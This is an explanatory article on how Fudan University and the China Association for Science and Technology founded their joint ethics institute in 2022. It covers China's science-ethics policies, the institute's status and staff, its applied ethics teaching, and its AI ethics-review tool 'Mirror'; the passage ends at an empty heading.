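# The founding and institutional setting of Fudan University's Institute of Science and Technology Ethics and Human Future

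## China's 2022 policy on science and technology ethics

The Institute of Science and Technology Ethics and Human Future at Fudan University in Shanghai conducts research and teaching on the ethics of fields such as artificial intelligence (AI), biomedicine and neurotechnology. Fudan set it up on 13 November 2022 jointly with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body of China's scientific societies.

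Fudan University's English-language profile of the institute, *CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future*, cites the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (关于加强科技伦理治理的意见) as background to the founding. China's central authorities published this policy document on 20 March 2022. It is about nine pages long in English, and much of it concerns the approval and supervision of research projects. Only a few clauses concern the kind of work an ethics institute does, and they are less strongly worded than the rest.

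### Ethics, integrity and safety

*Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, in a 2025 translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines science and technology ethics (科技伦理) as the "value concepts and behavioral norms that must be followed" in research, technology development and similar work. Under its five principles, scientists should advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life (which includes privacy, informed choice for participants and the treatment of laboratory animals), treat social groups fairly, keep risks under control, and be open about their work.

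The science ministry's earlier draft, which CSET translated as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), began by describing ethics as "the application of ethical thinking" to science. The 2022 policy dropped that phrase and kept a set of rules of conduct, which is closer to the work of a compliance office than to that of a philosophy department.

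Research integrity, a related subject, concerns honesty in doing and reporting science. Its typical offences are faked data and plagiarism, whereas an honest experiment can still wrong the people it uses. Chinese regulators treat the two as separate terms. The review rules of 2023, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), require applicants to promise in writing to respect the requirements of both ethics and research integrity. But enforcement overlaps. Two of the officials whom Wu (2022) quoted on the Opinions, in *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good*, came from the ministry's Department of Supervision and Scientific Integrity. Under the amended science law, the ministry enters people who violate science ethics in its database of serious integrity breaches, according to *Are we ready for the revision of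 the 14-day rule?*, an article on Chinese embryo research rules.

Technical AI safety is the separate engineering problem of building AI systems that behave reliably and stay under human control. The Opinions list AI as a priority field, alongside the life sciences and medicine, but set no technical requirements for it. The AI rules of 2026 are the first in which ethics review and AI safety overlap in detail.

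### From the gene-edited babies to the Opinions

The researcher He Jiankui announced through the media that he had edited the genes of human embryos to protect them against HIV, and that the experiment had produced twin girls. Huanqiu's *科学研究怎样守好伦理之门*, a report on a 2019 ethics seminar, dates the announcement to 26 November 2018. He received a three-year prison sentence in 2019 and a fine of 3 million yuan for offences that included forging ethics approval documents, according to Asia News Network's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, the forgery convinced the government that the existing review system could not cope with risky research.

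Scientific bodies including CAST then called for a top-level expert group on research ethics, according to a speaker in *Research ethics*, a panel discussion among Chinese scientists and ethicists. A central reform committee approved the plan for a national commission on 24 July 2019, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)* (2019). *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* dates the commission's founding to October 2019, while *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* dates it to 2020 and adds that the commission formed subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI. October 2019 is more likely, since it closely follows the July approval and another article also gives 2019.

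The Ministry of Science and Technology released its draft of the policy for comment on 28 July 2021. Nearly eight months later, the General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the final text.

The Opinions are not a statute passed by the legislature, and their issuers write of turning important ethics norms into law later. CSET's translators note that the title changed from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions", which they consider a loss of authority. But the issuer also changed, from one department of one ministry to the central offices of the Party and government, which sent out a notice requiring all regions and departments to implement the text. The change of issuer probably matters more in practice, because a ministry has little power to direct other ministries and none over the Party. Wu, writing in the People's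 Daily, called the document the country's first national-level guideline of its kind, but *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), a client briefing from the law firm Han Kun, describes the Opinions and related texts as broad guidance with few provisions that anyone could apply.

The final text changed some of the ministry's draft. It no longer calls the national commission the "highest" advisory, review and regulatory body in the field. It requires committee approval for all work on people or laboratory animals, whereas the draft required it only when the ethical risk was high. Its penalties still include fixed-term bans from publicly funded research, but not permanent ones.

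### Who must do what

The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission guides and coordinates the system and draws up a list of high-risk activities. The ministry runs the commission's secretariat from day to day. The commission's member institutions write norms and handle oversight and education, each in its own area. Local authorities and sector ministries supervise the organisations that answer to them.

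The policy places the heaviest duties on the universities, institutes, hospitals and companies that do the research. Those doing ethically sensitive research in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI must have an internal ethics review committee, which assesses particular projects and can refuse them. They must also give the committee what it needs to work independently. An organisation that cannot form its own committee must commission another organisation's committee. Project leaders must stay within what the committee approved. The organisation investigates suspected violations first, and its superiors step in when the organisation itself or its head is under suspicion. Penalties range from stopping the project and recovering the money to temporary exclusion from government-funded research. Party members also face Party discipline.

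These duties are compulsory, so a university that does sensitive medical or AI research must have a review committee. They don't require it to have an institute that studies and teaches ethics, which is a different kind of body.

### The clauses that bear on a university institute

Clause IV.4 comes closest to describing an institute's main work. The authorities undertake to support institutions, think tanks, societies and individual scientists in exploring the ethics of science, and to strengthen forward-looking research on the ethical problems of innovation. Any obligation falls on the state, so a university that does nothing breaks no rule. The clause provides no budget and no procedure for choosing whom to support. The ministry's draft had a more ambitious goal, "a theoretical system" of science ethics "with Chinese characteristics". The final clause includes only stronger theoretical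 research, though the opening section of the Opinions still refers to an ethics system with Chinese characteristics.

Under the same clause, China is to promote and join international discussions of major ethical issues and the drafting of international rules. An earlier passage mentions contributing "Chinese wisdom and Chinese solutions" to global governance. This international work requires people who can argue capably about philosophy abroad. Universities are well suited to it, but the clause does not assign it to them.

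Clause III.3 promotes the creation of a China Society for Science and Technology Ethics, which the ministry's draft had not included. According to Fudan University's *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (2025), the society was still in its preparatory stage more than three years later, when it hosted a forum at Fudan in November 2025. The clause also imposes a duty on existing scientific societies, which "shall" mobilise scientists, spread knowledge of ethics and strengthen cooperation with universities, hospitals and companies. This is the most relevant sentence in the Opinions for a joint venture between CAST and Fudan, although a lecture series could be enough to meet the requirement.

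Clause VI.1 makes ethics an "important" part of undergraduate and graduate education in relevant disciplines and encourages universities to offer courses. The draft had made ethics "compulsory" and expected universities to offer the courses. The clause also calls for better ways of training specialists, to build a professional corps quickly. The draft had wanted these specialists to have a background in both science and ethics, but the final text does not specify a background. Clause VI.2 is firmer and requires sector departments and research organisations to train review committee members regularly. This training needed teachers, but few Chinese institutions in 2022 had staff whose main job was the ethics of technology.

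Section VI.3 covers public communication. (English versions of Chinese policy often translate 宣传 as "propaganda", though the word also covers ordinary publicity.) The authorities encourage scientists to discuss ethical issues with the public, and encourage societies, associations and research institutes to set up platforms for spreading knowledge of ethics. The clause is partly about education and partly about managing opinion. Where public attitudes might cause trouble for a line of research, scientists and their employers are to guide people to view it scientifically.

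The Opinions neither require nor propose that universities found research institutes for ethics. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a later article on biomedical research in China, still urges the country to establish several national-level institutions for research on ethics governance as soon as possible, chosen from qualified universities and research organisations. The Opinions did give a university that wanted an institute good political reasons for founding one and language for describing it.

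### What CAST is

CAST brings together China's national scientific societies. It is officially a "people's organisation" (人民团体), neither a ministry nor an independent association in the Western sense. The Party leads it from inside. Fudan University's *Ethics in the AI Era* (2025) introduces Wang Jinzhan, a senior CAST official, as a member of CAST's Party Leadership Group and Secretariat. CAST's separate standing shows in how the National Health Commission (国家卫生健康委) addressed its February 2023 notice of new rules on medical research ethics, *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), which went to provincial governments, the bodies under the State Council, and CAST by name.

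CAST nevertheless works alongside ministries and sometimes ahead of them. It is listed first among the eight issuers of *2023年全国科学道德和学风建设宣讲教育工作要点* (中国科协, 2023), a national plan for teaching scientific morality that lists integrity education and awareness of ethics governance as separate aims. In *Review and prospect of the construction of governance system*, Ge and An (2022), two researchers at CAST's policy research arm, the National Academy of Innovation Strategy, treated the national commission and the Opinions as the start of a new phase. Drawing on CAST's investigations, they singled out three open problems: putting the policy into practice, settling who is responsible, and the ethical literacy of scientists. Their article appeared in September 2022, so CAST staff were already studying how to carry out the Opinions before the institute opened less than two months later.

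### The review rules of 2023 and 2026

The trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews provided the practical rules that the lawyers had found lacking. Ten bodies issued them, including the science and education ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a committee of the Central Military Commission, and CAST. The covering notice, in 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), is dated 7 September 2023. The rules were published on 8 October and took effect on 1 December. Article 1 lists the Opinions as part of their basis.

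A review committee must now have at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law, people of both sexes and someone from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend a normal review meeting, and two thirds of those present must approve a project. The committee normally decides within 30 days, or within 72 hours in an emergency, and reviews approved projects at least once a year. The organisation must register each new committee on a national platform within 30 days.

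For seven kinds of research the committee's approval is not enough, and a panel of outside experts must also agree. The list includes the following:

- basic research that alters the genes of human germ cells or early embryos
- clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness
- algorithms able to mobilise public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake

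The ethics commission's role also changed. It had approved the medical rules of February 2023, but the September notice cites the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created that spring. Under Article 40, the ministry directs oversight and should listen to the ethics commission's professional and academic advice.

China issued separate ethics review measures for AI in 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had opened a consultation in August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The final measures, reprinted in *清风物语* (2026), a clean-conduct bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect immediately. They were announced publicly on 3 April. CAST was again one of ten issuers, according to SESEC's *China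 Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, which also notes that the measures create no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws.

Reviewers of an AI project now assess human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. The controllability criterion brings questions from AI safety into ethics review. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, committees must ask whether a model stays robust in extreme situations and under interference, whether users can intervene in its basic operation, and whether its makers have a plan for monitoring it and for emergencies. Organisations without a capable committee can turn to specialised service centres, which may review projects and train staff for other organisations. The rules address universities more explicitly than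 the 2022 policy did. Article 6 encourages them to do research on AI ethics review and Article 8 promises support for courses and for training specialists, but founding an institute remains their own choice. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme, starting in the provinces that already host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

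## How the institute was set up in November 2022

The fullest public account of the founding is a short article that Fudan University (2022) published on page 2 of its campus newspaper on Sunday 20 November, a week after the event. Fudan's Party committee runs the newspaper, according to the front page of the same issue, so the article is an official account. It is good evidence of who came and who signed, but it is unlikely to include any disagreement between the partners.

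### The ceremony of 13 November

CAST and Fudan signed an agreement to build the institute jointly and unveiled its plaque on the same day. Wang Jinzhan, of CAST's Party leadership group and secretariat, signed for the association, and Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan, signed for the university. Han Qide (CAST's honorary president), Jiao Yang (secretary of Fudan's Party committee) and Jin Li (Fudan's president) witnessed the signing.

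At a Chinese public university, the Party secretary ranks above the president. Fudan's charter assigns leadership to the Party committee and responsibility to the president. Both Jiao and Jin were present, which means that Fudan treated the agreement as a matter for the whole university. A deal between CAST and one department might have needed only a dean.

Fudan seems to have had a standard format for signings with important outside partners, so the CAST ceremony does not mean that the institute was exceptional. Fudan reported that Chen had also signed a cooperation agreement with the government of Macau, witnessed by Jiao and the president at the time, Xu Ningsheng. Four days after the CAST ceremony, Jiao took part in another signing, with the People's Daily.

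CAST's delegation is harder to interpret. Its most eminent member, Han, was both president of CAST and a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national political advisory body, in 2015, according to the CAST journal 科技导报 (2015). By 2022 his CAST title was honorary, so he brought prestige more than executive authority. The working official was Wang, one member of a leadership group. When CAST opened a similar centre in Beijing in January 2019, the officials at the launch included Huai Jinpeng, the head of CAST's Party group, according to Tsinghua University's *Inaugural Ceremony Held for Center for Science and Technology Development and Governance* (2019).

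The following year, however, CAST sent a more junior official to Fudan. On 15 December 2023, Fudan University reported, Song Yurong, deputy head of CAST's publicity and culture department, signed a memorandum with the university on preparing the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. By CAST's standards, then, the institute's founding was a fairly senior occasion, but not one for its top executive.

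### One Chinese name and several English ones

The plaque bore the name 中国科协-复旦大学科技伦理与人类未来研究院, literally "CAST–Fudan University Institute of Science and Technology Ethics and Human Future". In its *Institute Overview*, the institute calls itself the "CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future", where FDU stands for Fudan University. This version omits "Science" and has "for Human Future" instead of "and Human Future", which makes the human future the purpose of the ethics instead of a second subject of study.

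Other Fudan offices have used different versions of the name. The School of Philosophy's *Research Institutions* page and a Fudan personnel page of January 2026 both drop the CAST prefix. Two Fudan websites reported on the same forum in November 2025 but gave the institute different names. The institute's report, *Ethics for an Intelligent Future*, kept the CAST-FDU form, while *Ethics in the AI Era* used "CAST-Fudan Institute of Ethics and Human Futures", which leaves out technology. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) used "Institute for Science and Technology Ethics and Human Futures".

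The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) also used the literal translation in *Notice for First Anniversary Celebration Series of AI-HSS* (2025), which announced a talk by the institute's director, Wang Guoyu. All these names refer to the same institute, and the Chinese name is the safest to search for.

### What a jointly built institute is

The Chinese term for the arrangement is 共建, "to build jointly". A university and an outside organisation sign a contract to set up an institute and agree on what each will contribute. Universities write their own rules for such bodies, and the clearest are those of East China Normal University, also in Shanghai. Its *华东师范大学非实体研究机构管理办法（2019 年修订）* (2019) divides "non-entity" research institutions into two classes. The university creates ordinary centres on its own authority, out of one or more departments, and jointly built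 ones by agreement with an outside legal person, such as a company, another university or a local government.

The university gives neither class of institution its own administrative rank, staff posts, budget or offices, and a host department looks after them. Unlike the other class, a jointly built institution depends on an agreement with its partners. Its director serves for as long as the agreement runs, and if the partners let the agreement lapse, the institution submits a final report and the university abolishes it. A partner company must pay at least 1 million yuan a year, or 300,000 in the humanities. A partner university or research organisation has no fixed minimum contribution, but the application must show where the money will come from.

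A legally separate institute, by contrast, is a legal person that can sign contracts and hold property. Zhejiang University keeps such institutes under separate rules, according to its 2020 measures on natural-science research institutions. The China Association for Science and Technology also has subsidiaries. Its 2019 budget covered 16 directly affiliated units, including the China Science and Technology Museum and the National Academy of Innovation Strategy.

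Fudan's own rules resemble those of East China Normal University. Under *复旦大学校级研究机构管理办法* (2008), a non-entity institution has no official seal, may hang its plaque only on campus and may not sign legally binding documents with outsiders. It normally cannot apply for research projects in its own name. Its director should be a member of Fudan's staff. For a joint laboratory or centre, the partners must put the following in writing:

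- the purpose, research field, immediate tasks and longer-term goals
- the resources and the form of organisation
- the length of the partnership
- each side's rights and duties, and how they will settle disputes

It is unclear whether these rules apply to the institute. They date from 2008, are administered by Fudan's science and technology office, and were written for partnerships with companies, public institutions and academic bodies. CAST is a "people's organisation", which is not clearly any of these. The institute also looks more substantial than the typical non-entity centre, since the personnel page lists a postdoctoral station with its own secretary and three supervisors. Still, nothing public suggests that the institute is a separate legal person. Fudan is one, and most likely employs the staff and signs the contracts.

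The agreement would settle the matter, but neither side appears to have published it, and no public source gives its budget, its term, or the division of costs between CAST and Fudan. The 2008 rules set three years as the usual term for a joint laboratory or centre. A three-year agreement signed in November 2022 would have expired in November 2025, but the institute was still launching new work in July 2026. Either the partners chose a longer term or they renewed the agreement without much publicity.

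### CAST's earlier university institutes

CAST had used the same arrangement at China's two most prestigious universities four years earlier. On 18 December 2018 it opened an institute for the culture of science with Peking University, headed by Han Qide, according to Huang (2018), *CAST-PKU Culture of Science Institute launched*. Peking University had approved the institute that November together with a new department for the history of science, technology and medicine, also under Han, according to its *Department of History of Science, Technology and Medicine Introduction*. The partnership thus helped the university develop an academic discipline. The institute could also act under its own name, and in November 2021 it was one of the 16 founders of a national consortium of science and culture venues, alongside the Palace Museum, according to 科技导报 (2021).

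The Tsinghua centre opened on 16 January 2019, 29 days after the one at Peking University, and is closer in subject to the Fudan institute. Tsinghua University's *Center for Science & Technology Development and Governance* (2024) places it in the School of Public Policy and Management, with the schools of social sciences and life sciences as partners. Its research topics include ethical frameworks for bioethics, digital ethics and environmental ethics. The centre also aims to influence legislation and present China's views abroad.

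The Opinions may not have led CAST to the idea of an ethics institute, because CAST already had a university centre for the governance of science more than three years earlier. Ethics may have been part of that centre's work from the start, though the list of topics dates from 2024 and Tsinghua could have added ethics later. The centre opened 51 days after He Jiankui announced the gene-edited babies, which makes an early interest in ethics plausible but doesn't prove it. Of CAST's three ventures, the one at Fudan was the first to have ethics in its name.

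Jiao called the institute an important step in the planned cooperation between Fudan and CAST, and thanked CAST for its long-standing support. Her remark suggests earlier agreements, but the newspaper article mentions none and no other public record of one is known. Her word for the plan, 布局, also describes the opening placement of stones in Go, so she may have been thinking of later steps. The memorandum of December 2023 fits that reading.

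A third agreement, which could be mistaken for part of the same series, came after the institute's founding and has no visible connection with it. On 31 May 2023 Fudan signed a strategic cooperation agreement with the Shanghai Association for Science and Technology, according to China Daily's *Fudan, Shanghai Association for Science and Technology sign co-op agreement* (2023). This is the city's association, not the national CAST, and the agreement concerned innovation and training in Shanghai. The ceremony also launched an international base for brain-like intelligence.

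### The reasons given on the day

Wang Jinzhan asked why CAST should support the institute. Fudan's newspaper summarised the answer, saying that Chinese science needed attention to ethics for its own development, that the Party centre and the State Council had made this a major task, and that it was part of CAST's duty and mission. The second reason almost certainly refers to the Opinions, which the general offices of those two bodies had issued. The third can also be connected with the Opinions, which placed duties on scientific societies.

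Jiao began by saying that a new scientific and industrial revolution was changing the world, and that how to govern the ethics of science had become a 必答题, a compulsory exam question. She presented the institute as a response to national need and a way to carry out the spirit of the 20th Party Congress, the five-yearly meeting that had set the Party's course in October 2022.

She also described the institute as a step in Fudan's effort to build an "autonomous" system of knowledge, meaning scholarship that relies on Chinese concepts instead of borrowed ones, and promised that Fudan would improve its internal management of science ethics. That promise is the closest to the compulsory parts of the Opinions, though the article does not explain how a research institute would contribute to such management. Han spoke mainly about the role of philosophy.

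The reference to the congress is weak evidence of motive, because Chinese public institutions routinely cite the latest congress in the months after it, whatever they are announcing. Wang's reference to the Party centre and the State Council is stronger evidence, since it points to a decision about this particular subject.

Neither the speakers nor the reporter names the Opinions in the article, but the wording is close. The opening paragraph refers to shaping a culture of "science for good" (塑造科技向善的文化理念), and the same Chinese phrase appears in the October 2022 measures that the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to carry out the Opinions. The institute's later *Institute Overview* makes the link explicit, but it introduces the founding with "Against this backdrop" and does not call the policy the cause.

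### From the draft to the founding

The public events leading up to the ceremony took a little under sixteen months, or 473 days.

| Date | Event | Days before or after the Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2021 | The science ministry releases its draft for comment | 235 before |
| 20 March 2022 | The central authorities publish the Opinions | 0 |
| 12 October 2022 | The Chinese Academy of Sciences issues its own measures to carry them out | 206 after |
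| 22 October 2022 | The 20th Party Congress closes | 216 after |
| 13 November 2022 | CAST and Fudan sign the agreement and unveil the institute | 238 after |

The congress closed 22 days before the ceremony, which is very little time to conceive an institute, negotiate with a national organisation and get the plan through a university. Fudan's 2008 rules require an application from a host department, a review by the responsible office and approval at a meeting chaired by the president. East China Normal University also requires a feasibility study and an opinion from the department's academic committee. Even if Fudan's leaders hurried the plan, they had probably begun work on it before the congress met.

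The 238 days after the Opinions are a more realistic period for all this, but neither partner has said when the talks began, and the idea could be older. Anyone at CAST or Fudan who read the ministry's draft in the summer of 2021 knew then that the state wanted more research and teaching on the ethics of science.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which was directly carrying out instructions, took 206 days to respond to the policy, about a month less than CAST and Fudan. Its Party group named the Opinions in the first line of its notice and assigned tasks to particular offices, beginning with the supervision and audit bureau. CAST and Fudan worked at a similar pace, but they have published no comparable document tying the institute to a clause of the policy.

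## The institute's place within Fudan University

The institute formally belongs to the whole university, but in practice it is closest to the School of Philosophy. At its founding, Fudan planned for it to combine the expertise of the departments that work on the ethics of science and to form research teams from several disciplines. Its two main subjects were global health ethics and the ethics of digital technology and AI, which a philosophy department could hardly cover well without doctors and computer scientists.

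### Which part of Fudan it belongs to

Fudan and its School of Philosophy both list the institute among their research bodies. In May 2025 the university listed it as one of 49 institutions under the heading 校级实体(运行)科研机构, roughly "university-level research institutions that are, or operate as, entities". Fudan's 2008 rules for non-entity centres therefore probably don't apply to it, and it may well have its own staff posts and budget.

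The same list marks the institute and ten others as 筹, "in preparation", even though Fudan's newspaper had reported the institute's formal establishment two and a half years earlier. Either Fudan had not finished approving the institute's internal status or nobody had updated the list. The second is quite possible, since the list also lacked an AI institute that Fudan had unveiled that March.

The School of Philosophy lists the institute first among the 11 entries on its *Research Institutions* page. The institute's *Dean* page gives the School's office in the Guanghua Building as the director's contact address. The institute's overview names four partners inside Fudan: the School of Life Sciences, the School of Computer Science, the institute for brain-inspired intelligence and Huashan Hospital. It does not name the School of Philosophy, presumably because the institute is based there.

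In other respects the institute and the School are separate. The institute has its own postdoctoral station, and the two appeared as distinct organisers of the November 2025 forum. The institute is probably a university-level body hosted by the School, though Fudan has not published any document that states this explicitly.

### Wang Guoyu, the director

Wang Guoyu has directed the institute since it opened and has been a professor in the School of Philosophy since March 2016, according to her CV on the institute's website, *Guoyu Wang* (2026). She earned her first degree in philosophy at Fudan in 1984 and taught there until 1989, then studied philosophy and German literature in Berlin. She spent most of her later career at Dalian University of Technology, where she specialised in the German philosophy of technology.

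Her outside posts connect the institute to policymakers. She sits on the medical ethics subcommittee of the national ethics commission and on Shanghai's expert committee on AI ethics. She is also vice-chair of a CAST committee that deals with science ethics in consultations with the United Nations. The School's faculty page lists her institute post alongside her professorship, so the School treats the directorship as part of her work there. Because she holds both positions, the institute and the School have little need for a formal agreement about who decides what. This arrangement might be harder to maintain under a director from medicine or computer science.

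### Han Qide's case for philosophy

At the founding ceremony, Han Qide, a scientist, argued that the institute needed philosophy, the School's discipline, as its 主帅, or commander-in-chief. He saw ethics as fundamentally a matter of philosophy, and philosophy as fundamentally about the meaning of being human. He therefore thought the institute had to make progress in theory, and that it could solve applied problems only by answering the question of what makes people human.

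The argument is too strong if taken literally. Hospitals have to decide whether a consent form is adequate even though philosophers have never agreed on what makes people human. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics often agree that a particular trial is too dangerous. If the institute had to wait for the theory to be settled before doing applied work, it would have little to offer a regulator or a review committee.

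A weaker version is more convincing, because some of the institute's topics do raise old philosophical questions. One of Wang's 2024 articles, written with Y. Yang, concerns the "identity crisis" that implanted brain-computer interfaces may cause. Whether an implant can turn a patient into a different person is primarily a philosophical question that no set of regulations settles.

Han's view puts philosophy in command, which implies that when the institute works with other departments, philosophers choose the questions and doctors and engineers supply the facts. This keeps the institute from merely serving other people's projects, but scientists may see its work as outside commentary and ignore it.

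### The earlier ethics centres

Fudan already had a cross-department ethics body, the Center for Biomedical Ethics (生命医学伦理研究中心), which is six years older than the institute. Fudan University (2016) reported in its campus newspaper that the centre was founded at a bioethics forum that opened on 18 November 2016. The School of Philosophy, the School of Life Sciences and Huashan Hospital had proposed the centre. The forum was about precision medicine, which tailors treatment to individual features such as a patient's genes.

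The centre was to do basic research, build a Chinese "discourse system" for bioethics from the country's own ethical traditions, advise on laws and train people across disciplines. Fudan later gave the institute tasks much like these, with digital technology and AI as the main addition.

Several of the same people were involved. Wang became the centre's director and Han the head of its academic committee. Jiao Yang, who was Fudan's Party secretary both then and in 2022, presented Han's letter of appointment to him. Han was already CAST's honorary president, although CAST was not among the centre's founders. The working relationship behind the institute thus began more than five years before the Opinions and two years before the announcement of the gene-edited babies.

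Fudan does not appear to have published a founding date for its Center for Applied Ethics, and Wang's CV does not list the centre, so it could be older or younger than the institute. UESTC introduced Wang in December 2025 as director of both centres and the institute.

There is no sign that the institute formally absorbed either centre. Wang's CV of June 2026 still lists the biomedical post as current. The School's list of research institutions includes neither centre, but it lists another centre twice, so the omission proves little. Most likely both centres still exist in name alongside the institute, while the institute does much of the work. It has the same director, and two of its four partners inside Fudan, the School of Life Sciences and Huashan Hospital, helped to found the biomedical centre.

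### Staff and students

The institute is small, with 26 people listed on its overview page: 8 full-time researchers, 5 postdoctoral fellows, 11 doctoral students and 2 master's students. The page is undated, but it was online in May 2026 and mentions software that appeared in July 2025, so the figures date from between those months. The institute's research grants come from national and city agencies, including the science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

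In January 2026, Fudan's personnel office listed two postdoctoral supervisors besides Wang. Yin Jie works on biomedical ethics, and Yang Qingfeng works on the ethics of data and AI. The institute therefore has a senior specialist in each of its two founding subjects, in addition to the director.

The institute's website also has sections for an academic board and affiliated faculty. University institutes usually bring in professors from other departments through affiliated posts, but the English *Affiliated Faculty* page is empty, though it may just be unfinished. If the page is accurate, other departments take part through joint projects rather than appointments, and the institute's only permanent expertise in medicine or computing is whatever its eight researchers have.

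### The master's degree in applied ethics

China added a professional master's degree in applied ethics to its national catalogue of graduate subjects in 2022, the year the institute opened. A professional degree prepares students for a kind of job rather than mainly for research. The State Council's degree committee and the education ministry placed the new degree under philosophy, according to Sun Chunchen (2024) in *科技伦理为何如此重要*.

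Sun, who heads the national ethics society, argued that traditional ethics alone could not deal with the problems of new technology. He wanted graduates trained in several disciplines to take part in research projects from beginning to end, so that technical considerations would not crowd out ethical ones. As a leader of the profession, he had an interest in the degree's success, and he offered no evidence that graduates were yet having this effect.

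Fudan's master's programme in applied ethics belongs to the School of Philosophy. The institute's overview is inconsistent about this. Under its goals, the institute describes training people "by awarding master's degrees in applied ethics", but later it describes itself as supporting the School's programme. The second description is more accurate because in China the university confers degrees. The institute also counted two master's students when the programme had already recruited three cohorts, which suggests that most of the programme's students are enrolled through the School.

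The programme covers science and technology ethics, medical ethics and the ethics of big data, and prepares students for jobs in government, research institutions and technology companies. The institute leads work on two national textbooks, *Medical Ethics* and *Introduction to Applied Ethics*. Wang also chairs the national steering committee for the degree, which gives her a say in how other universities teach it. This influence may matter more than teaching the institute's own few students.

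### The institute and the review committees

The ethics review committees that the 2022 policy requires are responsible for approving research projects. The institute's published tasks do not include this, and Fudan would need the committees even without the institute.

Keeping the institute separate from the committees makes sense because it runs joint projects with the schools and hospitals whose research the committees judge. The institute would be in an awkward position if it had to turn its partners down.

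Individuals can still do both kinds of work. Wang heads the ethics committee of an international programme in Shanghai on the human phenome (the full range of a person's measurable traits), a post separate from her directorship. She also studies ethics committees, and in 2024 published an article in *Nature Human Behaviour* on their role in promoting responsible research in China.

### "Mirror", a tool for ethics review

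The institute's best-documented project with other departments is "Mirror" (一鉴), software that helps ethics committees examine research proposals. According to Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025), Mirror was unveiled on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

The institute's main partner was Fudan's Institute of Trustworthy Embodied AI. Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical body, usually a robot. China Daily's *Fudan University unveils embodied AI institute* (2025) dates that institute's unveiling to 31 March, less than four months before Mirror's. Mirror is software that reads documents, and Jin's *Shanghai's Fudan University Sets Up New Embodied AI Institute* (2025) lists language processing and technology ethics among the partner institute's fields. The School of Philosophy, the School of Life Sciences and Zhongshan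 Hospital also worked on Mirror, with support from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

At the core of the first version was a language model trained further on data from ethics reviews. Around it the developers built four modules:

1. The rule updater regularly collects new policies and regulations.
2. The rule graph builder arranges them in a network, by level and by field.
3. The rule matcher finds the rules that apply to the project under review.
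4. The rule reviewer checks the project's documents against those rules, labels the level of ethical risk, points to the relevant passages and drafts a report for the committee.

All four steps take the existing regulations as given, although Han had wanted the institute to start from the question of what makes people human. Philosophers can still shape Mirror, for instance by deciding how it should weigh a vague rule against a specific one, but no part of the tool depends on the theory that Han thought had to come first.

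The model has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small for a language model. A hospital can therefore run it on its own computers and keep patients' data on the premises.

Fudan reported that the model's reviews were more accurate and of higher professional quality than those of leading Chinese open models and advanced foreign closed ones. It published no scores, did not name the other models and did not describe the test. The result is plausible, because a small model trained for one narrow task can outperform a larger general one, but outsiders cannot judge the margin without figures. Ethics experts at Fudan and Zhongshan Hospital, where the developers piloted the system, reportedly praised it. Their praise does not show how often Mirror misses serious risks that experienced reviewers catch, which a committee would need to know.

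Fudan University launched version 2.0 on 17 July 2026 and explained more clearly who did what. The institute led the work with Wang's team in the School of Philosophy and two teams from the embodied AI institute, led by Xingjun Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang, who is also a vice-president of Fudan. Yajun Yang's team from the School of Life Sciences also contributed, and Zhongshan Hospital helped calibrate the review rules and check the system in clinical settings.

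The biggest change was adding medical AI, in response to the AI ethics review measures China had issued four months earlier. The developers also trained the system on feedback from experts so that it would reflect the experts' priorities, standards and professional language. This should make its reports more useful to a committee, though it may also lead the system to miss what the experts tend to overlook. Version 2.0 can answer questions during a review and check whether an application is complete.

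The launch announcement describes an expansion from basic research to six new areas: life sciences, biomedicine, medical devices, organ transplantation, ethics review for journals, and medical AI. It lists basic research and medical AI as calibrated and the other five areas as still under development.

The same announcement describes the system as both "successfully deployed and put into operation" and in pilot use, at Fudan's research office and at a national base for medical AI led by Zhongshan Hospital. "Pilot" is the safer word because Fudan again published no test results. The announcement presents Mirror as an assistant to ethics committees, which still make the decision on each project.

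## The stated mission and how it compares with the 2022 policy

At the institute's founding in November 2022, CAST and Fudan gave it an openly national mission. Fudan University reported that it was meant to help build an "autonomous" Chinese discourse system (a set of concepts and terms) for science ethics. It was also meant to help the state draft laws, policies and plans, help control ethical risks, and increase China's discourse power (话语权), the ability to shape the concepts and rules used in international debate.

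The current English overview of the CAST-FDU Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future describes the core mission in more universal terms. The institute aims to "harmonize technology with human values", draw on cultural wisdom, guide sustainable development, and foster "inclusion, equity, and innovation".

### What changed and what depends on the audience

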